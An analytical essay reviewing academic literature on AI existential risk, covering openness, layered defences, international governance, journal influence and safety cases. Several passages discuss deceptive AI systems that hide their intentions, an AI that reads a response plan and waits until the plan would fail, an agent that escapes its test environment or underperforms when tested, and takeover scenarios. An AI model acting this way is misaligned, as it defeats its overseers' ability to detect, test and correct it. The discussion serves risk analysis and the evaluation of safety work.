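Bostrom asks whether openness speeds up AI in the near future and whether faster AI would be good. Free software spreads quickly, since one person's use takes nothing from anyone else. But a rule that forced companies to share everything might reduce research, because they would earn less from ideas that rivals could copy. They would still have some incentives, such as a head start, sales of related services and the ability to hire researchers who want to publish. Bostrom therefore finds the effect of a general rule unclear,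 but thinks one developer sharing more would plausibly speed progress. He expects faster AI to do more good than harm in the short and medium term.

Bostrom's long-term worry is a race between developers. If the leading developer is 12 months ahead and a safety method would delay it by six, it can use the method and still finish first. If openness about code and science shrinks the lead to three months, a developer determined to win has to skip the method. But secrecy could leave the benefits of AI with a small group. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) called the fear of concentrated power justified and described the AI safety community as divided. Bostrom recommends partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. METR's six days at OpenAI in 2026, which came after the damage, were a small example of this.

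When Bostrom wrote, the leading companies regularly published their research. The present dispute is mostly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Weights aren't one of the six items on his list. People can use them to run a finished model without learning how its developer made it, so releasing weights spreads capability faster than scientific knowledge.

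In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A three-month lead is too short for the six-month safety delay in the example above. The comparison isn't exact, because the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, and a follower that learns from the leader's products may never overtake it.

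The benefits Bostrom expected have also arrived, as have some of the harms. American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) describes attackers who combine automated tools with cheap open models, although the British agency thought good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

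Bostrom doubted that developers could share the useful parts of basic AI research while holding back the dangerous ones, because the same techniques serve many purposes. Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. On this evidence Bostrom's doubt was reasonable, since general progress added far more hacking skill than the filter removed.

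A new *Global Policy* paper on this subject could ask which tests a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights, and what other countries can do if the developer's own government requires no tests. It should probably leave "openness" out of its question. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so the question about other countries needs an answer before the release.

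### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks by where people could stop them. This scheme is meant to help a funder decide what to pay for, unlike Avin and colleagues' scheme, which starts from the system that breaks.

The first stage is the origin of the catastrophe, and the defence is prevention. The origin may be natural or human. A disaster caused by a few people is "unseen" if they don't know of the danger, an "accident" if they know but don't intend harm, and "malicious" if they intend it. If many people cause it, the names for the same three cases are "latent", "commons" and "conflict". At the second stage, the damage spreads around the world unless people respond in time. The damage may be large from the start, grow suddenly through a point of leverage, such as the command of nuclear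 weapons, or cascade in many steps like an epidemic. At the final stage, whether anyone survives depends on resilience. A catastrophe can kill everyone directly, ruin the habitat, or remove an ability that humanity needs in the long run.

The probability of extinction from a given risk is p = c × g × e. Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. With invented values, the effect of halving each factor looks like this:

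| Measures | c | g | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Better prevention | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Better prevention and response | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.25% |
| All three | 10% | 25% | 5% | 0.125% |

Three halvings, in any order, cut the risk to one eighth. But equal cuts in percentage points have very unequal effects. Ten points off c would halve the original risk, ten points off g would reduce it by only a fifth, and ten points off e would eliminate it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask how many times they can halve each factor with the money available.

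That usually favours spreading a large budget. Suppose halving any layer's factor costs $10 million the first time and $20 million the second. A government with $30 million could halve one factor twice and cut the risk to a quarter, or halve all three once and cut it to an eighth. The exception is a layer where money achieves little. Once a large asteroid has hit, hardly any response could keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food.

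Their AI example is a system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. They classify its origin as unseen because nobody knew of an algorithm that could behave this way. That label now looks out of date because developers discuss the danger openly. A takeover would be closer to an accident, or to a commons risk if competing companies all accepted the danger to keep up. This changes the advice from scanning for unknown dangers to failsafe designs and agreements between competitors.

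The product remains valid for AI, because g and e are conditional probabilities, but a measure aimed at one factor can change the others. Suppose the 20% chance of catastrophe consists of 10% from clumsy AI systems and 10% from deceptive systems that hide their intentions. The clumsy systems have a g of 20% and an e of 5%, and the deceptive ones have a g of 80% and an e of 50%. The total risk is 4.1%. An audit that catches every clumsy system and no deceptive one halves c but only lowers the risk to 4.0%, because the remaining systems are much harder to stop. A funder who used the halving rule would expect 2.05%.

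Shared tools also link the layers. If a company uses one AI model both to check new systems and to run its emergency response, a single fault can defeat both. An AI that can read the response plan may also wait to act until the plan would fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers and warn that a deliberate agent could anticipate people's survival plans. The simple calculation is safer to use for accidents in which software fails without resisting anyone.

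An author writing about AI takeover also has to redefine e. People could survive and still lose control to AI forever, so e should include the probability that they never regain it. This would reduce the importance of food stores and shelters and increase that of being able to run power grids and governments without AI.

### One institution or many

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list bad global governance among the conditions that weaken every layer, but don't design a better system. In *Fragmentation and the Future*, published in *Global Policy* the same year, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether one central institution should govern AI internationally or whether many separate ones should continue to do so. They compared the options using the history of environmental, trade and security agreements. The table applies their criteria to the institutions of 2026.

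| Criterion | Which side it favours | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Central body | No worldwide body can stop a company from training a model |
| Efficiency and participation | Central body | A UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both review the science, and small states have to follow both |
| Speed and flexibility | Separate bodies | UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so one state can block a result |
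| Deep rules or broad membership | Separate bodies | The EU's AI Act binds 27 countries in detail, while the UN's dialogue on AI is open to all members and binds none |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | States can take an issue to whichever forum suits them |
| Coordination of policies | Depends on the design | The Global Partnership on AI joined forces with the OECD in 2024, but the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence |

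Forum shopping can do harm when a powerful state moves an issue to a forum it controls, but it can also help when an issue is stalled in its current forum. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. These two countries have the strongest AI companies and can agree faster than 190 states could, but the other states are not part of the dialogue.

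An author who recommends either a strict agreement with few members or a mild one with many needs evidence on how easily developers can move abroad. Suppose a strict agreement would prevent 80% of dangerous training runs in countries that do 30% of them, which is 24% of the world total. A mild agreement that prevents 20% of the runs in countries responsible for 90% would prevent 18% of the total. The strict agreement would prevent more if developers stayed put, but if a third of the runs it stops moved to countries outside it, its effect would drop to 16%, less than that of the mild one.

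Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, and six years later it has. They also advised watching whether the separate institutions began to organise themselves. The merger at the OECD is some evidence that this is happening, but the two scientific reviews are evidence against it.

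Their six trade-offs don't have fixed weights, so two readers can accept all of them and still disagree. They applied them to very advanced AI, where the criteria conflict most. A body that might have to stop a takeover would need more power than one that sets standards for chatbots, and would have to act much faster than international institutions usually do. A more limited proposal, such as a central body only for incident reports, would be easier to defend to a referee.

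### What the journal now publishes on AI

RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists ten Global Policy articles from June 2025 to September 2026 with AI, algorithmic warfare or autonomous weapons in the title. None of the titles includes extinction, superintelligence or takeover.

Four of the papers are about war. Johannes Geith explains the bargaining over rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the heading "Lowest Common Denominator". Alessandra Russo uses American and Israeli deployments to ask whether AI affects the democratic conduct of war. Jonathan Kwik examines military AI that produces the answers commanders want to hear, and Anna Nadibaidze studies how American technology start-ups talk about algorithmic warfare. All four make security arguments, but about weapons that armies already use or plan to buy.

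The other six articles are about governance and power. Xiaojun Li examines public trust in global AI governance across rival countries, and Huw Roberts, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi offer a framework for evaluating governance initiatives. Fragmentation comes up again in Nele Noesselt's article on China's ambitions and Africa's wish for digital autonomy. The remaining three are about Chinese think tanks, the different interests in cyberspace and AI, and governance of and by AI. None of the titles is about harms to individuals, such as discrimination or job losses, though some articles may discuss them.

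Global Policy still publishes articles on human survival. In September 2026 it published Heikki Patomäki's article on what the absence of visible alien civilisations implies for humanity's future. RePEc also lists a May 2025 article by Ćirković on reducing "civilizational vulnerabilities", though neither article has AI in its title.

Titles are a rough guide, since an article on governance could still give extinction as the reason to act. Still, the journal's focus has clearly shifted since Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues wrote for it. The editors may have lost interest in extinction, or the people who wrote about it may have gone elsewhere, especially after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. A new paper on takeover could respond to more of the journal's recent articles if it started from military AI or fragmented governance and introduced catastrophe as the worst outcome.

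### Use by governments

A government uses a paper when it adopts a method, figure or recommendation from it. A footnote that cites Bostrom for the definition of existential risk is only a mention, because the policy would be the same without the footnote. By this standard, there is little evidence that officials have used any of the four papers.

British universities have a reason to look for such evidence, since the national research assessment, the REF, rewards effects outside academia. One REF case study, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, covers Bostrom's work and the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković. It describes his research on how assumptions about the future shape public policy, but that description doesn't show that an official changed a decision because of the research.

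The Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risks* (2017) comes closer. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped choose its three proposals from over 100. The report argues that individual nations will invest too little in preventing disasters because the benefits go to everyone, which is the kind of collective action problem that *Global Policy* looks for. Helping to select proposals exposes policymakers to the research, but they may still not act on it.

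The term "existential risk" has spread further than the arguments behind it. The American Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. It defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Bostrom's definition also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and he devoted much of the 2013 article to catastrophes that people survive. A takeover that left humanity alive but powerless would be an existential catastrophe under his definition but not under the Act's. Whether or not the Act's drafters had read the article, their definition omits the part of his that matters most for AI.

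An author who hopes for more than this can make later use of the paper easier to trace. A recommendation with a named actor and a specific threshold is recognisable if a government adopts it, whereas "more international cooperation" could have come from anywhere. The author can also submit the paper to a public consultation, after which officials sometimes publish which proposals they accepted and why they rejected the others.

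## Checking whether technical alignment researchers use this work

It should be easier to find out whether technical alignment researchers use work from the five journals than whether officials do, because researchers list their references and officials seldom explain where an idea came from. Technical alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and on detecting when they don't, mostly by experiment or mathematics. A citation count alone won't show whether these researchers use a paper, because it can collect 200 citations from futurists and none from anyone who trains or tests a model.

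### Measuring uptake

The first step is to choose the papers before looking at any citations, because anyone who chooses from memory will pick the famous ones. One simple rule would be to take every paper on AI catastrophe that the five journals published between 2016 and 2024. The next step is to list the works that cite each paper, using an index such as OpenAlex or Google Scholar, and record the index and date. Citations of a preprint count too, because many technical researchers read that version, but self-citations don't.

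An index will miss some works. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The review team selected 112 studies from databases, then used a targeted search to add seven that the database search had missed, several because they used older terminology and some because the databases didn't cover them.

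The next step is to sort the citing works by field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a language model to classify papers as AI safety, AI ethics or neither from their titles and abstracts, with a confidence score and a brief reason for each. The same method would work with categories such as technical alignment, AI governance and existential risk, but a person should check a sample. Suppose 30 of 300 citing works are technical, and the model finds all 30 but also mislabels 5% of the other 270 as technical. About 14 of the 44 papers it labels technical would then be wrong, nearly a third.

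The last step is to check why each paper cites the earlier work. As with citations by governments, many are only mentions, but a paper may also use a result or a method from that work. Schuett's footnote to Baum's takeover paper is a mention, because his case for internal audit would be the same without it.

If 30 of 300 citing works are technical papers, the technical share is 10%. If 24 of those 30 only mention the earlier work, four use a result and two use a method, then technical papers that use something from the set are 2% of the citing works. If technical researchers published 3,000 papers in the same period, only 0.2% of those used anything from the set. An author could honestly report any of these percentages, so a study should give all three.

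Even the 0.2% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured how often a chain of co-authors connects two researchers. The chance of a connection within five steps was 23.6% for two safety researchers, 15.0% for two ethics researchers and 16.9% for one of each. The team compared the mixed pairs with the average of the other two figures, 19.3%, and found a gap. But the mixed pairs were better connected than the ethics pairs, so the gap partly reflects how closely safety researchers work together. A fairer comparison for the five journals would be with papers on similar questions in *AI & Society*, or with papers that exist only as preprints.

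Technical researchers don't always use technical work either. In 2017 DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a free set of simple environments for testing whether an AI behaves safely. A reviewer of the field who liked it found that, of the papers that cited it in the following year, only one had used the environments.

A quicker check is to search the reference lists of influential documents for the journals' names, starting with the latest International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. A citation in the Singapore Consensus would be better evidence that technical researchers use this work, because it sets out technical research priorities while the report is written for governments. The citing sentence would need to do more than define existential risk, though.

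### The Larks reviews

That reviewer was Larks, a pseudonymous forum author who compared research on AI risk every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between organisations. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a guide to technical research groups, lists these reviews among earlier overviews. Larks organised them mainly by institution, and included the Future of Humanity Institute, GCRI and CSER alongside groups that work on mathematics or machine learning. They are therefore one of the few places where someone judged papers from the five journals alongside technical ones.

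However, Larks wasn't a technical researcher. In the first review, *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, which covers work from 2016, Larks compared the task to a securities analyst's and admitted to not really following the mathematics in one paper. The verdicts are a well-informed donor's. A technical researcher might have been harsher, or might not have read the papers.

That review covers Bostrom's paper on openness, which *Global Policy* published the following year. Larks found much of it obvious once stated but valuable as a collection, and thought people who wanted to make AI open might ignore it. The review also covers a *Risk Analysis* paper, co-written by Owen Cotton-Barratt, on why societies protect people less well from unpredictable dangers than from predictable ones. Larks praised Barrett and Baum's fault tree as methodical and doubted that anyone in industry would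 have produced it. But the papers Larks considered most valuable that year were all technical, and none came from the five journals.

Larks's reading list for 2018, published that December, has about 140 entries. At least ten of them, about 7%, are papers that the five journals published then or soon afterwards. Seven appeared in *Futures* and one each in *Risk Analysis*, *Foresight* and *Global Policy*. None of the ten is mainly about AI, and their subjects include geoengineering, nanotechnology and radio signals from Earth. Most of the ten probably made the list because of where their authors worked. Larks called seven papers from that year excellent, but none of the ten was among them.

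One of the ten was Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which argues that some future technology could destroy civilisation unless governments greatly increase surveillance or policing. The 2021 review includes a *Futures* paper in which Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas urge researchers to look for new problems in AI governance instead of only solving known ones. The table gives Larks's opinion of these two and four others.

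| Paper | Journal | Year reviewed | Larks's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on openness | *Global Policy* | 2016 | Valuable strategy, but easy to ignore |
| Cotton-Barratt and co-authors on unpredictable dangers | *Risk Analysis* | 2016 | Solid economics, unlikely to affect AI risk much |
| Baum and co-authors on long-term trajectories | *Foresight* | 2018 | Could become the standard reference |
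| Liu and colleagues on vulnerabilities | *Futures* | 2018 | Useful mainly as a framing for policymakers |
| Bostrom on the vulnerable world | *Global Policy* | 2018 | Interesting anecdotes, little new |
| Liu and Maas on finding problems | *Futures* | 2021 | Heavy on buzzwords |

By 2018 Larks thought fewer strategy papers offered anything new and generally gave them less credit. A reader with this view will probably underrate much of what these journals publish. The second review, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, also covers papers almost exclusively, so an organisation that mostly briefs officials would get little credit for that work.

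Still, Larks also liked some work outside mathematics. In 2021 one of Larks's favorite papers was a law journal article by the policy researchers Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building advanced AI, and to help it. Hua and Belfield argued that this could break European competition law. A paper about one company's specific promise is much easier to act on than a new classification of risks.

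At least one donor, Larks, also used papers from these institutes, though in choosing where to give rather than for technical alignment research. Larks decided to donate to GCRI after the 2016 review and again after the 2018 one, having concluded that GCRI might have matched CSER's output on a far smaller budget.

### Bibliographies and maps

No later review seems to have taken over the same task. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* refers to "the late Larks reviews" and says that directing donations is not its main aim. It groups work by research agenda and suggests funding and staff numbers as a rough guide to size. The guide to technical groups uses a similar format. One row describes a team of about ten people who create standards and datasets for testing whether models are truthful. A fault tree or a proposal for internal audit has no obvious place in such a list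 until a team adopts it as a research programme.

Listing a paper in a bibliography doesn't show that anyone has used the paper. CSER sets separate search terms and inclusion criteria for each topic in its bibliography, and someone then assesses whether a publication is relevant. The text-based study by Kirchner and colleagues is more useful here because it suggests that an index built mainly from journals will miss many of the places where technical researchers might cite a paper.

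*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the peer-reviewed literature by linking terms that occur together in titles and abstracts. The largest of its four clusters includes trust, accountability and safety assurance, and another is about controlling agents safely in uncertain environments. The paper argues that this is a strong reason to treat AI safety as a natural extension of traditional technological safety. The map shows shared concerns, but not where researchers learned their methods. Including only peer-reviewed papers also favours the paper's conclusion, because safety engineers publish in journals and conferences while many alignment researchers post on forums.

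### How risk methods reached AI developers

AI developers can use a risk method without having read about it in any of the five journals. Safety cases are the clearest example. British regulators required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and nuclear engineers have long used them too. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

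A common format divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A developer might claim that an AI agent can't escape from its test environment, argue that it lacks the necessary skills, and offer as evidence that it failed in all 200 attempts. But even if the attempts were independent, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. The failures also don't show that the agent lacks the skills if it wasn't trying to escape. A *Risk Analysis* referee would ask about both problems, and anyone who reviews the case at an AI company should too.

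According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, there were few studies on safety cases relevant to AI before 2020. The number grew modestly between 2021 and 2023 and then rose sharply. The paper's 112 studies include 40 journal articles, 35 preprints and 31 conference papers, so researchers on this subject evidently do publish in journals. But the timing of the growth fits a response to more powerful AI better than a gradual spread from the special issues of 2009 to 2019.

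Probabilistic risk assessment also came from engineering. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how harmful each is. Nuclear engineers developed the method in the 1970s, largely with fault trees and similar diagrams. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues adapted it to advanced AI, and named nuclear power and aerospace as the industries they borrowed from. Barrett and Baum had applied a fault tree to superintelligence nine years earlier, though in a computer science journal.

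Publishing an idea first doesn't prove that it influenced later work. If a company's risk assessment contained Barrett and Baum's uncertain "AND/OR?" gates, or Baum's seven characteristics in the same order, that would be good evidence that someone had read their work. An ordinary fault tree would be weak evidence, because it could have come from an engineering textbook. METR's division of risk into means, motive and opportunity resembles Baum's equation, but this is also weak evidence because detectives have long used those three terms.

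A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a company might accept a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people. If its model would have a 1% chance per year of causing such an accident without safeguards, the safeguards have to cut that risk by at least 99%. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because developers can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate the resulting risk.

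Schuett also proposed internal audit in *Risk Analysis*. Anthony Barrett later led a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors included the technical researcher Dan Hendrycks. Vicki Bier, who handled Baum's takeover paper as editor, has written with Alexander Gutfraind on lessons for AI from nuclear safety. These cases suggest that people have done more than papers to connect the journals with AI developers. The methods appear to have come directly from engineering, although tracing the references in companies' safety cases could change that conclusion.

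### Testing the explanations

Paywalls can hardly explain why readers who had these papers made so little use of them, though they are a popular explanation for low uptake. In *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, Larks complained that a paywall would probably reduce the impact of the *Risk Analysis* paper on unpredictable dangers. But for six of the ten journal papers on the 2018 reading list, Larks linked to a copy outside the publisher's site. Larks also read Bostrom's paper on openness before *Global Policy* published it.

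A better test would use *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a free book that reprints four papers from *Futures*: Avin and colleagues' classification, Liu and colleagues' work on vulnerabilities, the review of estimation methods by Beard, Rowe and Fox, and the article on CSER's bibliography. A researcher could compare technical citations of these papers before and after the book came out with those of similar *Futures* papers that it left out. If paywalls reduce technical citations, the reprinted papers should gain more. Any reprinted papers that were already free on the journal's site would have to be excluded.

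Publication delay explains some gaps. At the end of 2016, CSER had no published research on its website and told Larks that it couldn't publicly share several pieces still in peer review. Larks therefore had almost nothing to assess and encouraged CSER to publish work before review. CSER's director later said that most of its postdoctoral researchers had only started in mid-2016. But delay can't explain low uptake of papers that have been available for five or ten years.

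Technical readers may also never come across these papers. When a reader asked how to keep up with the field, Larks named organisations' and authors' websites, reference lists, Google Scholar, social media and a newsletter by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Shah relied on other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a tool that filters new papers on the preprint server arXiv. Neither mentioned journals' contents pages. Readers who use these routes could easily miss a paper that exists only on a publisher's site, even if it is free.

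But the main reason is probably that technical researchers ask different questions. Someone choosing between two ways to train a model to refuse dangerous requests needs to know which works better, and the answer is the same whether the probability of takeover is 2% or 20%. Larks also valued theorems because later researchers can build on them, whereas a new overview often replaces an old one. Many papers in *Futures* and *Foresight* are closer to overviews.

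The lack of experiments seems less important. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, was largely a survey with a list of problems to work on, yet Larks put it among the best of that year. Machine-learning researchers could choose a problem and start, which they can't easily do with a scenario for the next century.

Defenders of the journals can reply that these papers were never meant for technical researchers. CSER's director answered Larks partly by pointing to work that had reached officials. Low technical uptake isn't a failing in a paper on treaties or fragmented institutions. Larks thought that governments would make no useful policy without agreement among leading machine-learning researchers, which would give even those papers' authors a reason to seek technical readers. That claim was too strong, since the European Union passed its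 AI Act while researchers were still arguing about loss of control, and the Act's usefulness doesn't depend on their agreement.

The reply also doesn't cover every paper. Baum's warning signs are mostly increases in what AI systems can do, which somebody has to measure. Schuett's auditors would need to understand how a company tests its models. Authors who give developers something to do can't fairly excuse low uptake by saying they wrote for governments.

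### Reaching technical readers

An author can start by finding the number in the paper that a technical researcher could measure and showing what would change if it were different. In the hospital example for *Risk Analysis*, better software leaves two escapes a year and staff training leaves five. If the software blocked only 97.5% of forbidden connections, it would also leave five, so it is the better purchase only above that rate. A security tester can check whether the software exceeds 97.5%, which is a more specific claim than "AI agents pose a serious risk to hospitals."

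It helps to involve the tester before submission, ideally as a co-author. Larks considered the Future of Humanity Institute's collaboration with a DeepMind researcher incredibly valuable. A co-author who runs experiments can also tell the others which of their inputs nobody could measure. The author should release the model as a spreadsheet or short program with every input visible, so that an evaluator with a better figure can substitute it without contacting anyone.

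The article also needs a free copy on the author's or institution's website, where readers like Larks look, and a short post on a forum that alignment researchers read. The post can use different vocabulary from the article. Larks liked a 2021 paper on imitation learning but complained that it never used the term "mesa-optimiser", which means a trained model that pursues a goal of its own. The forum post about the paper made clear that it dealt with this danger. For *Risk Analysis*, an author can write about containment failure in the article and use alignment researchers' terms in the post, with a sentence connecting the two.

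Finally, the author should send the post to people who compile newsletters and reviews, and to one or two teams that could use the result. A year later, the author can read the new citations and ask the teams whether they tried the model. Their answers may be more useful than the citation count, particularly if a team gave up on the model because an input was impossible to measure.
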